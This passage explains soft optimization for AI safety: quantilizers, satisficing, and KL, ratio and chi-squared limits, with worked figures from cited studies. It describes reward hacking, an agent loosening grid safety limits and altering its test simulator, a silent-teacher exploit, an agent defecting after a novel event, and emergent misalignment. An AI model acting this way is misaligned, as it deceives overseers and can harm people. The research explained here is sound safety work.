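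The base distribution is usually chosen to imitate people. A uniform base, which treats all actions as equally likely, would be useless for most purposes. For example, random motor commands would make a robot twitch. A uniform base may not be safe either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the kinds of agent it analyses. People's actions are more useful and mostly harmless, but a learned imitation of a person can act differently from that person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves that a KL limit becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the base is a model that predicts a trusted policy.

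An agent that accepts any good-enough result might also build a maximizer and hand its decisions over to it, since a maximizer is very good at getting such results. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution makes such delegation very improbable. The harm bound supports this, since building a maximizer is itself an action, and a quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely to take it as the base distribution is. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds successors.

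### Many choices in a row

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. An agent that makes ten independent choices at q = 1% can make a particular sequence of actions 100¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base, and its distance from the base grows to 46 nats. MIRI says ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Compounding does not matter if each choice does its own separate harm, because each harm stays within 100 times the base's, and so does their sum. The danger comes from harm that only a combination of choices can cause. For example, an agent might buy or sell one share every minute, where the base does either with probability one half. No decision can become more than twice as likely. But if another computer records each purchase as a 1 and each sale as a 0, and eventually runs the result as a program, a million ordinary trades could encode malicious software that random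 trading would practically never produce.

One remedy is to quantilize over whole plans instead of single steps, which keeps the factor at 1/q for the entire sequence but lowers performance. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and scores their sum. The base picks both at random and averages 1. Quantilizing each number separately at q = 1/8 raises the average to 1.88, but a harmful pair can become 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair at q = 1/8 limits that factor to 8 and averages 1.67.

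### When good plans are rare

If only one in a billion of the base's plans would cure a disease, an agent needs q to be around one in a billion to have a good chance of picking such a plan. The bound on harm then rises to a billion times the base's harm. Quantilizing at 1% gives an agent about as much selection power as picking the best of 100 options, or 6.6 bits. That might be plenty for finding an unusually good version of something experts already do, but it will not produce feats that experts would almost never manage.

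If q is too large, most of the agent's picks are mediocre, and if it is too small, the only actions left may be ones that exploit the proxy. When actions score highly only by doing harm, no value of q avoids both problems, and the designer needs a better proxy.

### Harm without a limit

The harm bound also assumes that hidden effects are never good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens without that assumption. Carey divides true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and a hidden reward for everything the designer left out. Human demonstrations serve as the base, and their hidden reward averages no worse than −k. If the hidden reward is never positive, then

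average true performance ≥ average explicit reward − k/q

Lowering q raises the explicit reward but also the possible hidden loss. Suppose an action's explicit reward is its percentile in the ranking, from 0 to 100, and k is 0.5:

| q | Average explicit reward | Largest hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
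| 0.1% | 99.95 | 500 | −400 |

Here 10% is the best choice, and going on to 1% wipes out the whole advantage over imitation.

The guarantee fails once hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large. Suppose people take a beneficial action 0.1% of the time, which does 1,000 units of hidden good, and a harmful action equally often, which does 1,000 units of hidden harm. Their hidden reward averages zero, so k = 0 and the base looks safe. If the harmful action is in the top 1% and the beneficial one is not, the quantilizer takes the harmful action 10% of the time and loses 100 units on average. The loss grows without limit as the hidden effects get larger. Carey proves that only exact imitation has any guarantee if hidden effects are unbounded in both directions. If losses are bounded and benefits are not, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantilization.

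In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that the case with no bounds fits a fully general, autonomous AI, because its actions could have consequences far into the future. A quantilizer might suit narrower tasks if doing a little better than a person is enough, people's instructions and demonstrations together cover everything important, and the agent doesn't make rare, very large benefits less frequent. Carey leaves open whether any important real task meets these conditions.

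The same analysis counts against some ways of mixing imitation with optimization. An agent might add a bonus for human-like behaviour to its reward and then always take the highest-scoring action. If there are very many possible actions, people would almost never take that exact one, so their demonstrations put no useful limit on the harm that action might do.

### Carey's three games

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the explicit reward was a flawed proxy. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finish line, but its reward was how far right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which the player could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. To build each quantilizer, Carey trained a network to imitate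 only the human attempts with the highest explicit reward.

The fully optimized agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved higher true performance than they did. In the hopping robot task, the quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation at q = 1%, but larger values of q hardly helped. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the theorem applied, because the hidden reward there could never be positive.

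The results probably differed from the theory because Carey's networks only approximated a quantilizer. There were 380 recorded pinball games, so a 10% quantilizer had only 38 to learn from. Language models can generate many more candidates themselves, which removes this shortage, but it is still unclear whether the model that generates them is a safe base.

### When the reward signal is corrupt

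Quantilization can also help when the reward signal is faulty. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues describe a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They prove that without some assumption about where corruption can occur, no agent can reliably do well. The robot cannot tell whether the false reward comes from the shower or from baking cakes.

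They then assume that at most a fraction f of states are corrupt and that high rewards are common: for any δ between 0 and 1, at least a fraction 1 − δ of states have a reward of δ or more. Their agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. At worst, all the corrupt states are in that group and are truly worth nothing. The chance of picking one is then at most f/(1 − δ), so

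average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees a true reward of at least (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt (f = 0.001), the agent loses at most about 0.06 out of a possible 1. Under the same assumptions, a conventional agent can lose almost everything, because it chooses the state with the highest observed reward, even if that state is corrupt.

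Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, over 100 runs. The table gives the average true reward.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
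| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning's observed reward was about 0.92 in every condition, but its true reward was almost zero. The quantilizer did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs because it stayed on the corrupt tile once it picked it. With a single goal tile, high rewards were rare, and the quantilizer's advantage nearly vanished at the strictest threshold.

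Random choice helps only if the options differ in how they earn their reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that many routes may lead to the same corrupt state, so an agent that picks at random among high-scoring routes will probably still end up there. Language models could have the same problem, since many differently worded answers can all exploit one flaw in a judge. Everitt and colleagues defined a more general agent that spreads its choices over different sources of reward, but called it impractical because it has to evaluate every possible policy.

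### Aiming for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for behaviour that aims at an acceptable outcome instead of the best one. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) describes the standard version, in which an agent tries actions at random until it finds one whose average reward is above a set aspiration level, then repeats that action.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that values each action by multiplying the action's share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall against the aspiration level. Repeating an action raises its value if it is good enough and lowers it otherwise, so the agent settles on good-enough actions and moves on from disappointing ones. If the aspiration level is too high, the agent never stops exploring.

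Satisficing alone doesn't protect against hidden harm, because a dangerous action can meet the threshold as easily as a harmless one. Protection depends on where the actions come from. An agent that draws actions from a trusted base and takes the first that meets the threshold is a quantilizer, and q is the share of the base's actions that meet it. If the threshold rises so that one action in a million meets it instead of one in a hundred, the upper limit on harm rises from 100 times the base's harm to a million times.

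An agent with a modest goal can still act in extreme ways if it maximizes its chance of reaching that goal. An agent that wants exactly one paperclip could raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by getting rid of anyone who might interfere.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that does not maximize anything. The agent receives a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of several quantities. For example, the instruction to buy ten oranges or apples at no more than one euro each becomes a set of acceptable combinations of oranges, apples and money spent. Once the expected totals of the agent's plan fall within the set, it has no reason to raise or lower any of them further.

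The agent uses a model of its environment to find average totals it can still reach from each situation. At each step it selects several candidate actions and gives each a target for the remaining steps. It then picks among them with probabilities that keep the overall average within the acceptable set. For instance, if the target is 10 units and two actions lead to averages of 6 and 14, the agent can choose each with probability one half. After seeing the result, it shifts the target to fit the new situation and, if necessary, shrinks it to stay within reach.

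Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals always land in the set if the agent's model is correct and the set was reachable from the start. The model must be finite, and no situation in it can recur, which rules out many real tasks. The proof covers only averages, so an agent that gets 6 or 14 units with equal probability meets a target of 10 without ever producing 10. The proof also doesn't guarantee any limit on harm to things outside the chosen quantities. To address that, they use the remaining freedom in choosing actions to apply heuristic safety rules, which steer the agent towards conservative behaviour.

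### Letting the proxy's accuracy set the limit

In Taylor's design, somebody picks q by hand and may be tempted to lower it. Jeremy Gillen's soft optimization instead derives the strength of selection from the quality of the proxy. The largest possible loss is k/q, where k is the proxy's average error. If better data halve k, the agent can halve q and select twice as hard without increasing that loss. Halving q uses another 0.69 nats of distance. In a similar rule from Aouad and colleagues, the budget grows with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

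Soft optimization does not eliminate the problem, since it still slightly favors actions whose scores are mistakenly high. If the proxy's errors grow quickly enough towards the top of the ranking, it can even be best to exclude the highest-scoring actions and choose from those just below. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggested sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Another doubted that this would help much in practice, because that band would usually contain bad actions too.

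### Stopping early with a proof

Gillen's approach needs an estimate of the proxy's average error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the angle between the proxy and true rewards to derive a point at which training can safely stop.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" begins by measuring how common overoptimization is in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. In the rest, it typically kept rising.

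Geometry explains why true reward can fall while training raises the proxy. In a small decision problem, each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy. True reward begins to fall when the point's path turns more than 90 degrees away from the true reward's direction.

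Suppose an assistant checks its facts with frequency x and pads its answers with frequency y, both between 0 and 1. The proxy reward is 2x + y, while the true reward is 2x − y. The directions in which these two rewards increase fastest are 53 degrees apart. Starting from zero, training raises x twice as fast as y until x reaches 1 and y reaches 0.5, where the true reward is 1.5. Checking can't increase further, so training then increases only padding. As y rises to 1, the proxy reward rises from 2.5 to 3 while the true reward falls to 1.

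Karwowski and colleagues assume that the developer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. True reward must rise as long as training moves in a direction less than 90° − θ away from the proxy, so training stops when the direction reaches that angle. In the example, the padding stage points 63 degrees away from the proxy. A developer who knows that the two rewards are at most 53 degrees apart must stop at 37 degrees, before the padding stage. If the developer wrongly believes that they are at most 20 degrees apart, training would continue up to 70 degrees and lose true reward in the padding stage.

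The rule depends on the direction of training, not the distance covered, so it can allow a long safe movement and forbid a short harmful one. However, a cautious estimate of θ can end training while true reward is still rising, and an estimate that is too low removes the guarantee. The geometry also requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which is available for a small grid but not for conversations with millions of people.

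### When full optimization ends in catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers a far more capable agent, which understands its environment completely and fully maximizes a proxy that scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. The designer specifies the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and never revises it. True reward ranges from −1 to 1.

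They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels that result from two kinds of ignorance. The first is that of an agent whose behaviour reflects no knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. Such an agent is useless but mostly harmless. For instance, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The second is that of a very capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary goal. This agent does much worse because it rearranges the world to suit that goal, and the average true reward of the results is close to zero.

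Their main theorem gives the least information about people's wishes that a proxy must contain if full optimization is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(t, b)

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is slightly more than the average true reward from maximizing an arbitrary goal. KL(t, b) is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities t and b. This divergence grows as good outcomes become rarer. The quantity p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taken for the most attainable outcome and averaged over possible environments. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to cover about 1/p safe outcomes before one is likely to be attainable.

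Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy is based on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could forbid these tricks but couldn't list all the others. They estimate that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

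That estimate depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. With t = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the formula gives about 4 million bits. A designer could supply that much with a few million yes-or-no judgements, which is expensive but possible. The coin term alone would reach a terabyte only if b were about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

### The assumptions behind the theorem

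The argument depends mostly on the assumption that true reward is independent from one outcome to the next. Knowing that one outcome is good then doesn't help predict whether any other is, however similar, so the designer has to supply a separate judgement for each. But real preferences have a lot of structure, and a single requirement such as "nobody gets hurt" rules out an enormous number of outcomes at once.

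Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, which assumes that outcomes fall into known groups and that all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching a whole group. They argue that this chance would still be tiny if similar outcomes are possible or impossible together. But if people's wishes divide the world into a few broad groups, and a capable agent could reach each group half the time, 1/p is only 2.

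The theorem also assumes that what people want is independent of what the agent can achieve. This is doubtful, since people form their preferences in the same world that determines what is possible. The theorem further requires complete knowledge of the environment and full maximization, and current training provides neither. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such models are safe to future work.

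### The right amount of pressure

A further theorem in the same paper, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents with limited optimization pressure. The agent now chooses its policy to maximize

λ × proxy reward − KL divergence from the reference

where λ is the optimization pressure and the reference picks at random among the best policies available without any knowledge of the world or of people's wishes. The theorem states that however few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the reference. It requires that the policies in the reference sometimes differ in true reward, since otherwise there would be nothing to gain by choosing among them.

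This is plausible because, when the pressure λ is small, each policy's probability changes in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above or below average. The gain in true reward is then approximately λ times the covariance of the two rewards under the reference. Any proxy that is even weakly correlated with true reward therefore helps at first, even if fully optimizing it would be catastrophic.

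The theorem proves only that a suitable pair exists. It gives no way to find λ, no minimum for the gain, and no assurance that a particular developer's proxy will work. Its reference policy is also ignorant, whereas a language model's has already learned a great deal about the world from its training text. Marklund and colleagues name two existing ways to limit pressure, a KL penalty towards a base model and early stopping, and note that both also limit how useful the system can be. They suggest that developers could avoid some of this loss by continually updating the proxy with human feedback while the agent works, which their catastrophe theorem does not cover.

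## Why a limit on average distance can still allow large harm

Suppose a reference model answers a prompt with working instructions for a weapon once in a billion tries. A new model under a KL limit of 10 nats could give that answer about 52% of the time. If the limit were instead a maximum probability ratio of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the new model could give it at most about twice in 100,000 tries.

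The second figure is a multiplication: 22,026 times one billionth is 0.000022. For the first, let p be the new probability of the dangerous output. The cheapest way to reach p is to shrink the probability of every other output by the same factor, which gives

KL = p × log(p / 10⁻⁹) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − 10⁻⁹))

Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a billion to 0.516. That output contributes 10.35 nats to the average distance and all the other outputs together contribute −0.35, so the total is 10 nats. The harmful output has become 516 million times as likely, but the natural log of that factor is only about 20, and it has a weight of only about half in the average. A limit on the probability ratio applies to every output separately, so a large increase for one output can't be averaged with small changes in the others.

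Tightening the KL limit helps little. At 1 nat, the probability of the dangerous output can still reach 6%. Holding it to 2 in 100,000 would require a limit of 0.0002 nats, which would leave almost no room for training to change the model. A ratio limit of e¹⁰ always keeps KL within 10 nats, because KL is the average log ratio and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it, but a KL limit of 10 nats does not keep every ratio within e¹⁰.

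Best-of-n sampling limits this risk because it makes no output more than n times as likely. The best of 60,000 draws is about 10 nats from the reference by the usual formula, yet it would give the weapon instructions at most 6 times in 100,000. Training can move a model the same 10 nats by making a single output much more likely. Someone who knew only the KL figure could not tell which had happened.

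### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The 52% is a worst case, and training will approach it only if doing so increases the proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. In this model, whether a KL limit fails in this way depends on how quickly very large errors become rare.

Errors are light-tailed if the chance of an error above t falls exponentially or faster as t rises, as it does for a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, with occasional gains and losses far outside the usual range.

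Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy reaches any average proxy reward you care to name while staying within any KL limit above zero. To build one, pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. Keep those outputs in their old proportions and scale everything else down. Each of them scores more than t, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The cost is approximately

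KL ≈ (c/t) × log[ (c/t) / P(score > t) ]

where P is the reference's probability. With heavy tails the log grows more slowly than t. As t rises, the cost therefore shrinks towards zero while the gain stays at c.

For example, suppose the reference policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ and c is 10. At t = 1,000, the reference passes the threshold once in a billion outputs and the new policy once in a hundred, with a distance of 0.15 nats between the two policies. At t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires 0.0003 nats. If the chance fell as e⁻ᵗ instead, the gain would require about 10 nats at either threshold. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require at least 50 nats.

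If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy within a tiny KL divergence of the reference must have nearly the same average true reward. So the new policy scores very well on the proxy and easily satisfies the limit, but its average true reward is about the same as that of the model it started from.

The construction works for any heavy-tailed quantity, and harm may well be one. If most of a reference model's outputs do no harm and a few do enormous harm, with a heavy tail, then no KL limit above zero bounds the new model's average harm. A ratio limit still bounds it, by the same one-line argument used for quantilizers.

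The result for light-tailed errors is more encouraging. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's true reward grow without limit.

Whether the errors are independent of true reward matters a great deal. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true reward follows a bell curve and the errors are light-tailed. The errors average zero at every level of true reward, but they occur only in outputs with middling true reward. When the threshold for measured reward is very high, almost every output that passes is a middling one with a large positive error, so the average true reward stays middling however high the threshold goes.

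The same split between heavy and light tails applies to an agent that accepts any output above a threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, an extremely high score nearly always comes from an extreme error, so raising the threshold eventually brings no true benefit. The same is true of optimizing harder with quantilizers and best-of-n. Their limits on harm still hold, but they no longer provide the benefit that was the reason for using them.

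These theorems show that bad policies exist within the limit, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, so true reward could rise. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap. An AI might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. More extreme exploits use more of the budget because they are rarer under the reference. The AI can free up that budget by exploiting less often or by letting its ordinary answers fall back towards the reference. Once exploits supply most of the reward, the AI loses less reward by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall.

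### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The score distributions mostly looked like bell curves. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens did, but random tokens are not much like the text a language model writes.

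Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts. The chat model would almost never produce it, since the log of its probability was about −1,340. A policy that gave this output 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A KL limit would work well in this case, because the exploit requires a large divergence and adds little reward.

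The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out one with a higher reward. If reward models do have light tails, it is also unclear why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true reward are not independent. Outputs with a large error may also have features people dislike, in which case optimizing for the error makes the outputs worse.

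A developer can avoid heavy tails by using a bounded reward. A program that marks answers as pass or fail never awards more than 1, so the catastrophic construction does not apply. But clipping a reward can distort it. A trading agent whose reward stops at some maximum has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond that point. A bounded reward also does not remove the problem of the one-in-a-billion output. If the dangerous answer passes the checker and nearly everything else fails, a policy under a 10-nat cap still maximizes its expected reward by giving that answer about half the time.

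### Closeness to an imitation of a trusted person

So far this section has assumed that the reference is trustworthy and that the problem is how distance from it is measured. In practice the reference is a model that learned to predict what people write, and Cohen and colleagues showed that staying close to such a model may be weak evidence of staying close to the people it imitates.

An imitator trained on a finite number of an accountant's decisions might give a 0.1% probability to wiring money to strangers, even if the accountant never does so. The accountant's distance from the imitator is then 0.001 nats, and a policy identical to the imitator has a distance of zero from it. Yet the policy is infinitely far from the accountant, because it sometimes does what the accountant never does. With an ordinary distance, two things close to a third must be close to each other, but KL divergence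 does not have this property. Training the imitator only makes the accountant's distance from it small, so a policy close to the imitator can still take actions the accountant would never take.

A capable agent could deliberately exploit this room. The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that mixes the predictions of every computer program that might describe the trusted person. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight in the mix. For any program that has predicted the person well, a second program can make identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and maximize reward from then on. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so the second program's weight relative to the first depends only on its extra length.

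If the switch takes 100 extra bits to describe, the second program has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first program's weight. If nearly all the weight was on the first program, an agent that follows the second is at most about 100 × log 2, or 69 nats, from the imitator. This bound covers everything the agent does after the switch, however long it runs. Under a cap of 10 nats, the agent could still switch about 15% of the time. A ratio limit of e¹⁰ would keep the switch extremely rare if the imitator gave it only this minimum weight.

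More data about the person would barely raise the safe KL limit, because simple events without precedent keep turning up, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, and the safe KL limit can rise no faster.

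Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so in 2024 Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, then a nearly state-of-the-art open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers had trouble tuning the usual penalty. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore built the agent so that its KL divergence from Mixtral could never exceed a set budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. This makes the experiment one of the few tests of a hard cap.

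The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and the scorer rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half a point. Silence was unlikely at first, so starting it used most of the budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence from the pattern in the text, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. Another language model compared transcripts and rated Mixtral's unoptimized teacher above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

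Real teachers surely answer a sad remark with repeated silence in fewer than one conversation in 22,000. Since 22,000 is about e¹⁰, Cohen and colleagues infer that the 10-nat agent was more than 10 nats from the human conversations in Mixtral's training data, even though it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

Making the conversations longer while keeping the total KL budget fixed lowered the average KL per token but did not make the agents behave more like Mixtral. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A fixed limit per token would therefore allow more total KL as outputs get longer, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total.

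One proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible description of the person gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a human for help. If the correct description is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take a given action. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person. The same argument works for a ratio limit.

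An agent based on the pessimistic imitator sometimes stops and waits for help, though it asks less often over time. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator, even approximately, for a large language model. And if the limit is on KL, it still constrains only an average. The agent is prevented from doing things the person would never do, but the probability of an action the person would take once in a billion times can still rise to 52%.

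### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

Two groups propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself:

χ² = the average, over outputs y drawn from the new model, of [ new(y) / reference(y) − 1 ]

If a reference model answers yes or no with equal probability and a new model answers yes 90% of the time, the chi-squared divergence is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.64. Large probability ratios raise chi-squared much more than KL. An output that becomes a million times more likely contributes a value of about 14 to the average in KL and a million in chi-squared, before weighting by how often the new model gives that output.

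For a fair comparison, each limit is just large enough to allow a policy that makes a fraction e⁻¹⁰ of outputs e¹⁰ times as likely and never produces the rest. The limits are then 10 nats of KL, a chi-squared divergence of 22,025, and a maximum ratio of 22,026. The table gives the highest probability that a single rare output can reach under each limit.

| Probability under the reference | KL limit | Chi-squared limit | Ratio limit |
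|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 52% | 0.47% | 0.0022% |
| One in a trillion | 39% | 0.015% | 0.0000022% |

If the output is a thousand times rarer under the reference model, the ceiling on its probability after training falls by a factor of 1,000 with a ratio limit, by a factor of about 32 with a chi-squared limit, and by at most a third with a KL limit.

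Chi-squared divergence also works for the heavy-tailed example. Moving the threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 reduced the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but it increases the chi-squared divergence from about 100,000 to about 100 million. The average of any quantity can rise by at most its standard deviation under the reference times the square root of χ². This bound requires the standard deviation to be finite, which is a much weaker condition than light tails. A ratio limit requires only that the reference's average harm be finite, which is weaker still.

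Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true reward. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference. If gains are in standard deviations under the reference, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

With r = 0.8, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy at a chi-squared divergence of 1 must gain at least 0.5 in true reward. If it gains only 0.6 on the proxy at the same divergence, the guaranteed gain in true reward is zero. A developer can measure the proxy gain and estimate the divergence, but r depends on the true reward, so estimating it requires a sample of trustworthy judgements.

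The χ² in this formula compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated diabetes patient to show why comparing only the actions at each step can miss harm. Because the proxy counted the price of insulin, the trained policy gave slightly less of it at each step than the reference policy did, and over time the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ widely for an agent that acts over many steps.

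Experiments in five simulated tasks tested the effect of penalizing differences in situations as well as actions, and of replacing KL with chi-squared divergence. In the diabetes task, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy without any limit lowered it to −599. A KL penalty on individual actions reached −73.4, no better than the reference. Penalizing both situations and actions reached −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, so nearly all the improvement came from including situations. Chi-squared did clearly better than KL in a small grid world (9.2 against 6.9), but KL gave the best result in a pandemic simulation. For a chatbot, chi-squared reached 16.94 and KL 16.81, from a starting point of 16.37.

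These figures somewhat overstate how well every method would do in practice, because each row uses the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer could not see the true reward. The method also needs a second neural network, trained during the run, to estimate how often the two policies reach each situation.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to direct training on preferences. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight β, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an output up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. Adding a chi-squared term reduces this to about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these expressions equal about 22,000 and 11. The method changes one line of the standard DPO algorithm, replacing the log of the probability ratio with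 the ratio plus its log.

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare the results with a baseline. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won.

| Penalty weight β | Passes over the data | DPO | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

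With a sensible setting and one pass over the data, the two methods perform almost equally well. A bad setting does much less damage with chi-squared. This may be partly because chi-squared moved the model less, as its KL divergence from the reference was far lower at the same β. Chi-squared still allowed overoptimization, and four passes at the higher weight reduced its score from 56.5% to 48.0%.

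Huang and colleagues prove that their method can compete with any policy the preference data cover well. But a strong penalty also holds the model back when the reward model is right and the best answer is rare under the reference model. The ideal penalty strength β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. The proof also assumes that people's choices reflect a consistent reward, and they show that no algorithm can offer an equivalent guarantee if preferences may be circular.

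Developers have been slow to switch away from KL. According to Lambert, alternatives tend to appear in one generation of research and disappear in the next.

### Small changes that do harm and large ones that don't

Chi-squared and ratio limits correct how rare outputs are counted, but none of the three measures accounts for what an output means. Emergent misalignment, found in 2025, is a test case. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models trained to write insecure code also behaved harmfully on subjects unrelated to code. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the study, the trained GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that humanity should be enslaved to AI, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions,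 while the original model gave none.

A change like this can be very small in nats. If the original model gives a misaligned answer one time in a million, raising that rate to 20% takes as little as 2.3 nats on the affected questions. If those questions are 1% of the measured prompts and nothing else changes, the average is 0.023 nats.

A harmless change can have a far larger KL divergence than a harmful one. Suppose a long answer has 100 places where the reference picks either of two synonyms with equal probability, and a developer trains the model always to pick the first. The meaning is the same, but the KL divergence is 100 × log 2, or about 69 nats. A ratio limit would be no easier to meet, since the new model's wording is 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as before. The silent teachers are a real example. With a 20-nat limit, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more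 turns into the conversation. The 10-nat limit was too tight for that change, although it had allowed much of the agent's silence.

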